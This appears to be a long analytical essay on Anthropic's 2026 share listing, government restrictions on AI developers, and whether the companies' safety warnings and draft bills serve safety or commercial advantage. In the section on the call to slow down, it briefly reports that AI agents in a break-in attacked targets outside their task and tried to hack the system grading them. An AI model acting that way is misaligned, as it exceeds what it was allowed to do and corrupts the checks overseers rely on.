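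A longer trading history would still not isolate the delay, because an abnormal return combines the effects of all the company's news that day.

### Other explanations for the rise

A gain of $190 billion is very large for a six-week delay. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profit by six weeks, and investors discounted the future at 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value, or $13 billion. The safety benefit might be similar in size. Halving a 2% yearly risk of $200 billion of damage would save a fully liable developer $2 billion a year, worth about $20 billion if the saving lasted forever.

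On those figures, greater safety could be worth more than the lost time, but only by about $7 billion, and by less if any customers switched to a rival. Most of the rise could be explained only if investors learned something else from the delay, such as that the next model was extremely capable.

Or they may have learned it from the rumours. Over the weekend, people in the industry said that Anthropic had cracked RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes Monday's rise to the rumours. If the rumours did cause the rise, the shares should have fallen once the truth came out.

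The research came out that evening, after the market closed. Anthropic's papers described a theoretical attack, using quantum computers, that only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards, and the company said there was no risk to today's security (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The shares held their value on Tuesday morning and closed at a record high.

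On 3 December US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use, and the shares reached another record. That counts against the idea that investors were paying for the ability to break RSA. They may still have been paying for the Claude models' broader capability, because unreleased versions had found the attack.

A new listing can also move sharply without much news. Anthropic had sold fewer than a tenth of its shares to the public, and investors had little history to judge them by. The stock was down more than 10% early on its second day, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). It first fell below the offer price on 24 November, and an analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the fall "the real price discovery". AiSeek noted that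 the stock's low that week was $73.85. Someone who bought at that price had made 24% by Friday's close, before Anthropic had announced any delay. Volatility makes a large move on that Monday less surprising, but it does not explain why the shares rose rather than fell.

If general market news caused the rise, shares in similar companies should have risen too, and some did. Seagate and Western Digital, which make data-storage equipment, rose more than 10% on 30 November. Micron, a memory-chip maker that owns shares in Anthropic, rose 6.7%. Nvidia gained only 1.4%, but it had lost more than a quarter of its value during November. Anthropic had listed on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. A rebound in technology shares could therefore account for several percentage points of the rise, though probably not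 all of it.

The gains later in the week may have had another cause. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 index could push the price higher, since funds that track the index must buy shares of the companies in it.

Finally, investors may have feared an indefinite halt or a government order, and been relieved that the delay was short and that no accident had caused it. But the shares had risen 11% on the Friday, so there is little sign that the price had fallen in anticipation of something worse. January may provide a better test. If relief drove the rise, the shares should fall when Anthropic announces any extension of the delay. Investors who value the safety work would have less reason to sell, although they might also take an extension as a sign that the work was going badly.

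The delay did not hurt the shares enough to outweigh everything else that happened on 30 November, though they might have risen further without it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Those choices might have been more informative than one short delay, but Anthropic had no daily share price showing how investors reacted.

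### Restrictions imposed by the government

In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) says the government did not want private companies to decide, through their usage policies, how AI could serve national security. The government relied on two statutes that let agencies exclude suppliers they consider a security risk, and it shut Anthropic out of government contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a ruling in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it.

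It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the designation, but investors still paid more for the company. They had valued it at $380 billion in February. On 28 May, with the lawsuit still undecided, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Even without the new money, the company's value had more than doubled in about three months.

This is poor evidence that the restriction was harmless and no evidence that it helped, because investors might have paid even more without it. A private company's valuation also changes only when it raises money, so an event study is impossible. Grogan argues that the prices were unreliable because the cloud companies that invested in AI developers also profited from selling them computing. Amazon had to value its stake in Anthropic partly with internal models.

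Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Anthropic had suspended two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and had then restored access. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so customers lost access to it for much of its first seven weeks. This account comes from the press, not the order itself, and the lost revenue is again unclear. But the suspension probably did investors more immediate harm than the November delay, because it withdrew models that customers were already using, while the delay postponed one they could not yet buy.

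Anthropic's value also rose over this period. At the offer price in November, counting options and convertible notes, the company was worth about $1.38 trillion before the new money, roughly 40% more than in May. Its sales had also grown, which may have hidden any loss in value from the suspension.

Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because they thought its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. That may have protected Anthropic from losing some customers to a newer rival model. But officials dealt with the companies one at a time instead of applying an industry-wide rule, and Fortune described the process as having "few rules or transparency".

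No share price yet shows clearly how investors would respond to a rule that slowed every developer. When the heads of the leading companies publicly supported pacing on 12 September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed. Alphabet was, but it is a $4 trillion company. If pacing added $50 billion to the value of Google's AI work, Alphabet's shares would rise by little more than 1%, which could happen on any ordinary day.

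## Are the companies' safety warnings a bid for advantage?

On 12 September 2026, two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. By then critics had spent at least a year accusing Anthropic of frightening governments into adopting rules that suited it. There is good evidence that Amodei believes his warnings. It is harder to tell whether a disinterested person would choose the same remedies, and the companies' lobbying record doesn't fully support either side.

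### The call to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do.

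Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he still called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment.

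The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, including to the way it trains models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
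3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models altogether.

Similar appeals had been building since July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune reported. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies, according to Semafor, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. The Trump administration was not persuaded. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as answering "We can't pause", arguing that China would not.

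### The accusation of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

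The charge became easier to make in 2026, because Anthropic had taken the lead. According to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead in place. Anthropic would also gain from some of the other measures Amodei wanted. In July he called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), both help Chinese developers build powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some American businesses use those models because they are cheaper than Anthropic's. Amodei did not call for a ban on open-weight models.

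The warnings can be sincere and still benefit the companies. The technology investor Gavin Baker told followers that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also accepts that Amodei believes the warnings, but argues that belief is not enough. Karpf writes that Anthropic was frightened enough to ask everyone to slow down, but "not worried enough to delay going public", and expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

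Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, Karpf argues, they will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will have to come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed. Competitors may not trust the evaluators. Olson notes that sceptics list many financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the group Amodei suggested for the job.

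Amodei's essay asks governments to impose the evaluators on every frontier developer, so Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is overstated. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also reports that Amodei had suggested an agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the power to halt a dangerous release. But no such law exists yet, so Anthropic can still dismiss its evaluators.

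*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a September Associated Press report carried by ABC News, raises a different suspicion by linking the warnings to the approaching midterm elections and stock market listings. In the report, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as its use in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

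Some of the critics have money at stake too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and The New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments in November 2025. Sacks disputed the report, and the White House had granted him ethics waivers. Restricting cheap open models would hurt start-ups that build on them, so an investor in start-ups has a reason to oppose restrictions. Jensen Huang, who has championed open models, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to their developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also favours open models, but Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and some of Anthropic, so it has financial interests on both sides.

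These interests don't make the accusation false, any more than Amodei's shares make his warnings false.

### The case that the warnings are sincere

Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is the fullest reply to the critics. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

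Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are the best-known outside experts. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. The third winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026.

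These people had little to gain from a higher share price, which makes them better witnesses than any chief executive, but some have ties to the companies. Alexander cites Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later served as a trustee of the body that elects much of Anthropic's board, and METR grew out of a charity he founded. Alexander wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, so he had taken a side long before October.

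Both sides can cite Coxon's testimony. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which says that people building AI earnestly fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." But Coxon resigned because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives anyway.

The leaders' past offers strong evidence that the warnings are not just a bid for advantage. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence. He did not work in technology then. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley's suggestions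 are close to the second and third steps of the 2026 plan, and Amodei had no Anthropic shares to protect at the time.

Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk was giving similar warnings in 2014. But in March 2023, within weeks of registering xAI, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, then built a competitor anyway. He could have held his belief for years and still acted on it mainly when it was convenient.

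Alexander's third claim is the hardest to judge. The warnings have caused the companies trouble. Markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause, President Trump dismissed talk of the risks as a hoax, and customers filed an antitrust suit within the week. A company that only wanted friendly regulators could have found an easier way. But Anthropic later completed the largest share offering in history, so the warnings did not stop investors from buying. The companies could also have been seeking an advantage and chosen a poor way to get it.

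### What other AI researchers believe

Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, for the views of researchers outside the companies. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as having published at leading AI venues. They answered in 2024, before the developments that changed Amodei's mind. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

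The outcome in the question is broader than extinction, since humans could lose control of their future and survive. Answers also vary widely. AI Impacts asked researchers a question with the same key phrase in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the average as 16.2%, so a minority gave very high figures. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round.

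Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about how an earlier round framed its questions and about funding from Open Philanthropy, which has ties to the effective altruism movement. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part, and worried researchers might have been keener to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, so committed campaigners are unlikely to have produced the result. Grace still advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

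A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less concern. It questioned more than 4,000 researchers, in the summer of 2024 according to Tech Brew (2025). About 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In response to an open-ended question about what worried them most, just 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. AI Impacts notes that only 4% of those invited responded.

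The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, worry more about misinformation from day to day, and expect AI to do more good than harm overall.

The argument about motives depends less on the level of concern than on who expresses it. If fear of extinction were a sales pitch, company researchers should voice it more often than academics. The 3% figure was about the same in both groups, and AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both. AI Impacts also found the same median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, when OpenAI was a year old and Anthropic did not exist, which makes it less likely that academics picked up the fear from the companies' publicity.

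That supports Alexander's view of the danger. It is weaker evidence about the remedy, since a researcher who fears AI may still dislike Amodei's plan. A newer survey in Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, bears more directly on the remedy, as more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### What the companies did about actual laws

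A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays are, because lobbying requires it to take a position on particular clauses. Anthropic and OpenAI have often taken different positions.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 (2024), safety duties for the costliest models | Asked for cuts, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Governor vetoed it |
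| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Had asked Washington to override state laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53 (2025), published safety plans and incident reports | Endorsed | Asked for companies that follow federal or European arrangements to count as compliant | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025), similar duties | Criticised its breadth, later welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Became law in a weaker form |

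California's SB 1047 is the most awkward case for Anthropic. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any disaster, and would have created a new state body to oversee frontier models. Anthropic asked legislators to drop both provisions, and they largely did. After those changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed even the weaker version, saying it would drive talent out of California and that regulation belonged in Washington. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI.

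Neither Californian bill fits Sacks's description of a rule designed to crush start-ups. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei made this point in his October 2025 reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Clark criticised the RAISE Act partly because he thought it might hurt smaller companies.

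Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits a milder version of the accusation. The company had been publishing a safety framework since 2023, so the law mostly required it to continue, while less careful competitors had to catch up. A former congressional staffer had described this tactic to Wei and colleagues. The law may still be a good one, but Anthropic gave up little by supporting it.

OpenAI's record looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation. During the fight over SB 53, it subpoenaed Encode, a small campaign group, for the group's communications about the bill. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Musk had funded its critics. In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for some disasters if they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. Anthropic has also drafted its own federal bill, which leaked.

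The companies' political spending also makes it hard to see their warnings as a plan to scare the government into regulating. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Much larger sums went into elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, giving as an individual, helped launch and fund Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund wants one national standard instead of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump.

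Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with sincere concern, but also with an attempt to buy the rules the company prefers. The same month, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate protections beforehand. It argued that stopping would not help if others carried on. Karpf's prediction that the company's commitments would weaken under pressure had already come true once.

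Amodei's requests in 2026 go further than SB 1047 did. They include an agency that could halt a release before any harm occurred, the kind of enforcement Anthropic resisted in 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the evidence of danger grew, and Anthropic went from trailing OpenAI to leading it. Either change could explain the new position, but because they happened over the same period, we can't tell from the timing which one did.

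### Safety advocates who own shares

Some people who funded AI safety research also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped set up the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also funded safety work, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which FTX's bankruptcy estate sold in 2024.

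Tallinn has publicly answered criticism of his policy, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He argues that refusing to invest would hardly slow down well-known founders, who have no trouble raising money, and that his giving depends on his wealth. The investment also pays best if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will most need funds. He concedes that the criticism is fair and says he hesitated because he might seem to approve of the company.

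Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake in Anthropic, worth at least $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. The transfer removes most of his personal gain, but the causes he funds still benefit if the share price rises. According to people who have discussed it with Anthropic's staff, Moskovitz had understood that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capability. Some of the staff replied that holding back had been a strategy for a time but never a commitment.

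Some of the evidence also has financial ties to investors. Moskovitz, an Anthropic shareholder, largely funds Open Philanthropy, which has supported AI Impacts, the project behind Alexander's survey. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so researchers have little reason to please any one donor.

The computer engineer Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he thought owning shares might bias his opinions and what he said about the company.

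### How sincere people come to serve their own interests

Wei Dai's second worry has experimental support. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit over a road accident. One person in each pair played the injured motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both guessed how much a judge had awarded, and an accurate guess earned a bonus. The motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 higher than the drivers when participants learned their roles before reading the papers, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards.

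Nobody in the experiment had a reason to lie, and an inaccurate guess cost them money. Their interest affected how they read the evidence.

Amodei formed his view of the danger before he had a stake in any AI company, much as the second group read the papers before learning which side they were on. The idea of coordination between developers also predates Anthropic. But he was already a large shareholder when he concluded that a careful company should stay at the frontier, that it could sell shares to the public without losing its caution, and that a slowdown should preserve the American lead. Those conclusions deserve more suspicion than the warning, and they also affect Anthropic's profits most.

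Selection adds to the effect. People who decide that nobody should be building these models tend to leave, as Coxon did, or never join. Investors fund founders whose beliefs allow the company to grow. As a result, the people who end up in charge may all sincerely hold beliefs that favor the company's growth.

Some employees have tried to protect themselves from being swayed by money. One Anthropic researcher keeps a written list of events that would be grounds for resigning, begun before joining and extended as new issues arose. It includes a severe breach of the company's safety policy, and the researcher has resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Such a list guards against deliberately putting money first, but it works less well against the bias that Babcock and colleagues measured, because the researcher must still judge whether a breach is severe.

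## Can a measure that profits its sponsor still be justified as safety?

Amodei's proposals could be good even if his shares have biased him as badly as assigned roles biased the people in the bargaining experiment. A company that makes fire sprinklers has an obvious reason to want a law requiring them in every hotel, but sprinklers still put out fires.

Disputes about AI companies' proposals often merge the questions of whether a measure reduces risk, whether its sponsor is sincere, and whether the sponsor should design it. Rejecting a measure because of who proposed it is the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic spreads fear to capture its regulators, that bears on the company's sincerity. His complaint that state rules hurt start-ups is about merit and needs its own evidence.

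People make the same mistake in reverse when they treat a sponsor's sincerity as proof that a measure has merit. Amodei worried about AI long before he owned any of Anthropic, but a legislator can't use that to decide whether a 60-day wait is better than a 30-day one. Sincerity may even make a company less wary of its own interests. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

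The phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, shows how the three answers can differ. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, resisted restrictions for years, then announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. By then it was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. Historians still argue about its motives, but the phase-out worked and the ozone layer is recovering. But some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. The phase-out was a good measure, though it was unwise to let the companies that sold the substitutes choose them.

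### How much a sponsor's word is worth

A sponsor's motive matters to anyone who has to rely on its judgement. Suppose that of 200 proposed measures, 100 are good, meaning they reduce risk enough to justify their costs, and 100 are bad. Before anyone comments, a given measure is as likely to be good as bad.

If a disinterested expert endorses 80 of 100 good measures and 20 of 100 bad ones, a measure with the expert's support has an 80% chance of being good. If a sponsor that expects to profit endorses 90 of the same good measures and 70 of the bad ones, a measure with its support has about a 56% chance of being good (90 of 160).

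| Response to the measure | Good measures | Bad measures | Chance that the measure is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert endorses | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Sponsor endorses | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Both endorse | 72 | 14 | 84% |
| Sponsor endorses, expert does not | 18 | 56 | 24% |

The last two rows assume that the expert and the sponsor judge independently. If the sponsor pays the expert, their judgments aren't independent, and the expert's support is weaker evidence.

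The sponsor's endorsement raises the chance that a measure is good by only six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. It would lower the chance if the sponsor endorsed bad measures more often than good ones, which could happen if the measures that reduce risk most also cost the company most. For example, if a sponsor backed 40% of good measures and 70% of bad ones, a measure it endorsed would have a 36% chance of being good. Critics who treat Anthropic's support for a bill as a reason to oppose it need to show that the company behaves roughly this way.

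A company's endorsement is stronger evidence that a measure is good when the measure would cost the company money, because it then has little reason to support a bad one. If it endorsed 50% of costly good measures and only 10% of costly bad ones, its endorsement would raise the probability that a measure is good to 83%, slightly higher than the expert's endorsement would.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the sponsor comments on measures somebody else wrote. A sponsor that writes its own measures can choose the version that suits it best from many that look equally safe. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that companies tend to set requirements they can meet. The consultant adds that the most important parts of a statute are usually the definitions and the burden of proof, which few people outside the industry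 will read.

### Tests that do not depend on motive

Readers who can't see into an executive's mind can still examine the measure. Five questions help.

1. Do disinterested experts support it? They should have no shares in the sponsor, no funding from it and no hope of a job there.
2. Does it bind the sponsor as tightly as its rivals? A rule can apply to everyone in the same words and still cost the sponsor nothing, if it requires what the sponsor already does.
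3. Would a cheaper rule achieve the same safety? If so, somebody should explain the extra cost, and keeping out competitors is one possible explanation.
4. Can outsiders verify compliance? If they can't, careful companies will bear the cost and careless ones will only claim to.
5. Would the sponsor accept the measure if the government taxed away its gain? In the earlier example of a testing rule, the leading developer made an extra $5 billion a year once three rivals had closed. If a special tax took exactly $5 billion, a sponsor that wanted safety would still support the rule, while one that wanted the money would lose interest.

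Nobody can measure the gain precisely enough to tax it, so the last test cannot be applied literally. The closest evidence available is what a company supports at a loss. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, the campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, listed ways Anthropic's conduct fell short of its principles. Amodei replied by listing costly choices, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices cost the company a lot, but suspects that other pressures forced several of them. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do freely.

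### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, a newsletter series on the industry.

| Principle | What a law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
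| Testing and audit | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each developer who check that its safety practices work as described |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build its successor |
| Pacing | A bar on training or releasing models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities |

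Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That describes the political response better than it describes expert opinion. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that regulation should add to companies' legal liability rather than replace it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

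The limit on recursive self-improvement has the clearest outside support. On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with a similar wait. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. For a set period after a model's last training update, they could sell it or use it for safety work but could not use it to automate their research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development and would be good for the world. They are not neutral, since they have advised one of its co-sponsors and already wanted a slowdown. But they are not developers hoping to protect a lead, and they support the bill for their own reasons, so their support is better evidence for the limit than another essay from Amodei would be.

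Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's own, and Anthropic would have to obey it too. A developer that waited 90 days by itself would lose most of three months to its rivals. If everyone waits, the leader may give up more than the others, because its model would probably have been the most useful for research. According to Parekh, Amodei calls Anthropic's present measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so a law would bind the company more firmly than it has bound itself.

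A requirement for embedded evaluators does worse on the second test, because Anthropic has already begun working with them and a law would mostly oblige its competitors to catch up. Anthropic's advantage may be small, since the heads of leading AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, Amodei notes, advocates similar steps across the industry.

The power to block a model would constrain Anthropic much more. A developer that leads the field reaches each dangerous capability first, so it would be the first the regulator could block. Parekh points out that testing and pacing together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even when no disaster was imminent. A company that only wanted friendly rules seems unlikely to ask for this.

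The blocking power is also the part least likely to become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Legislators may therefore adopt the risk assessments, which resemble what Anthropic already does, and drop the blocking power. Anthropic would then get credit for proposing a stricter law than the one it has to obey. To judge the five principles fairly, we have to consider which of them Anthropic keeps lobbying for when legislators start to bargain.

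Risk assessments are cheap, but outsiders can't verify them if the developer writes them alone. In his first pacing essay, in September, Amodei admitted of Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as a concession that a long report can be incomplete. The assessments pass the fourth test only when combined with the outside tests or the evaluators. California already requires some disclosure under SB 53, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

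The wait is even harder to check. Under Anthropic's version, a new model may work on safety and security from the first day. A tool that helps researchers understand a model's errors may also help them build a better model, so an inspector would need to follow the research closely to see whether a developer was cheating.

On pacing, Amodei suggested in September either a limit on the computing power that developers use for research into new capabilities, or thresholds that block a model if its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. That argument is reasonable, but thresholds also suit a company that thinks its safeguards are the best in the industry. Several of Anthropic's shareholders sell chips or computing, and Parekh notes that, unlike a limit on computing, thresholds would not directly reduce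 demand for chips.

A limit on computing would be easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge whether safeguards are adequate. SB 27 includes one, capping the share of a developer's computing that can go to frontier research. But such a limit slows careful and careless developers alike. An independent agency could reasonably choose either design, or both. Anthropic should not make that choice, because it affects the profits of Anthropic and its suppliers.

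Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He says obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. These two positions do well on the tax test because he has declined to ask for a single national rulebook or a legal shield, which are among the most valuable things an AI company could get from Congress.

### The leaked draft bill

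Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had shown lawmakers something rather different, a confidential draft bill that its lobbyists had been circulating. The company confirmed that the draft was its own and said it reflected proposals it had been making since June (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, was visibly unfinished, with some penalties left blank and an empty findings section (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

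The draft would make the Department of Commerce the regulator of frontier AI. Outside evaluators would examine the largest developers and their models every 180 days, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

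The draft also included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. States could no longer set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation for AI developers, but would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI.

| | Leaked draft, September | Amodei's principles, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a model | A court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | A government agency, through a defined procedure |
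| When | Mass harm is imminent | Safeguards lag behind capabilities |
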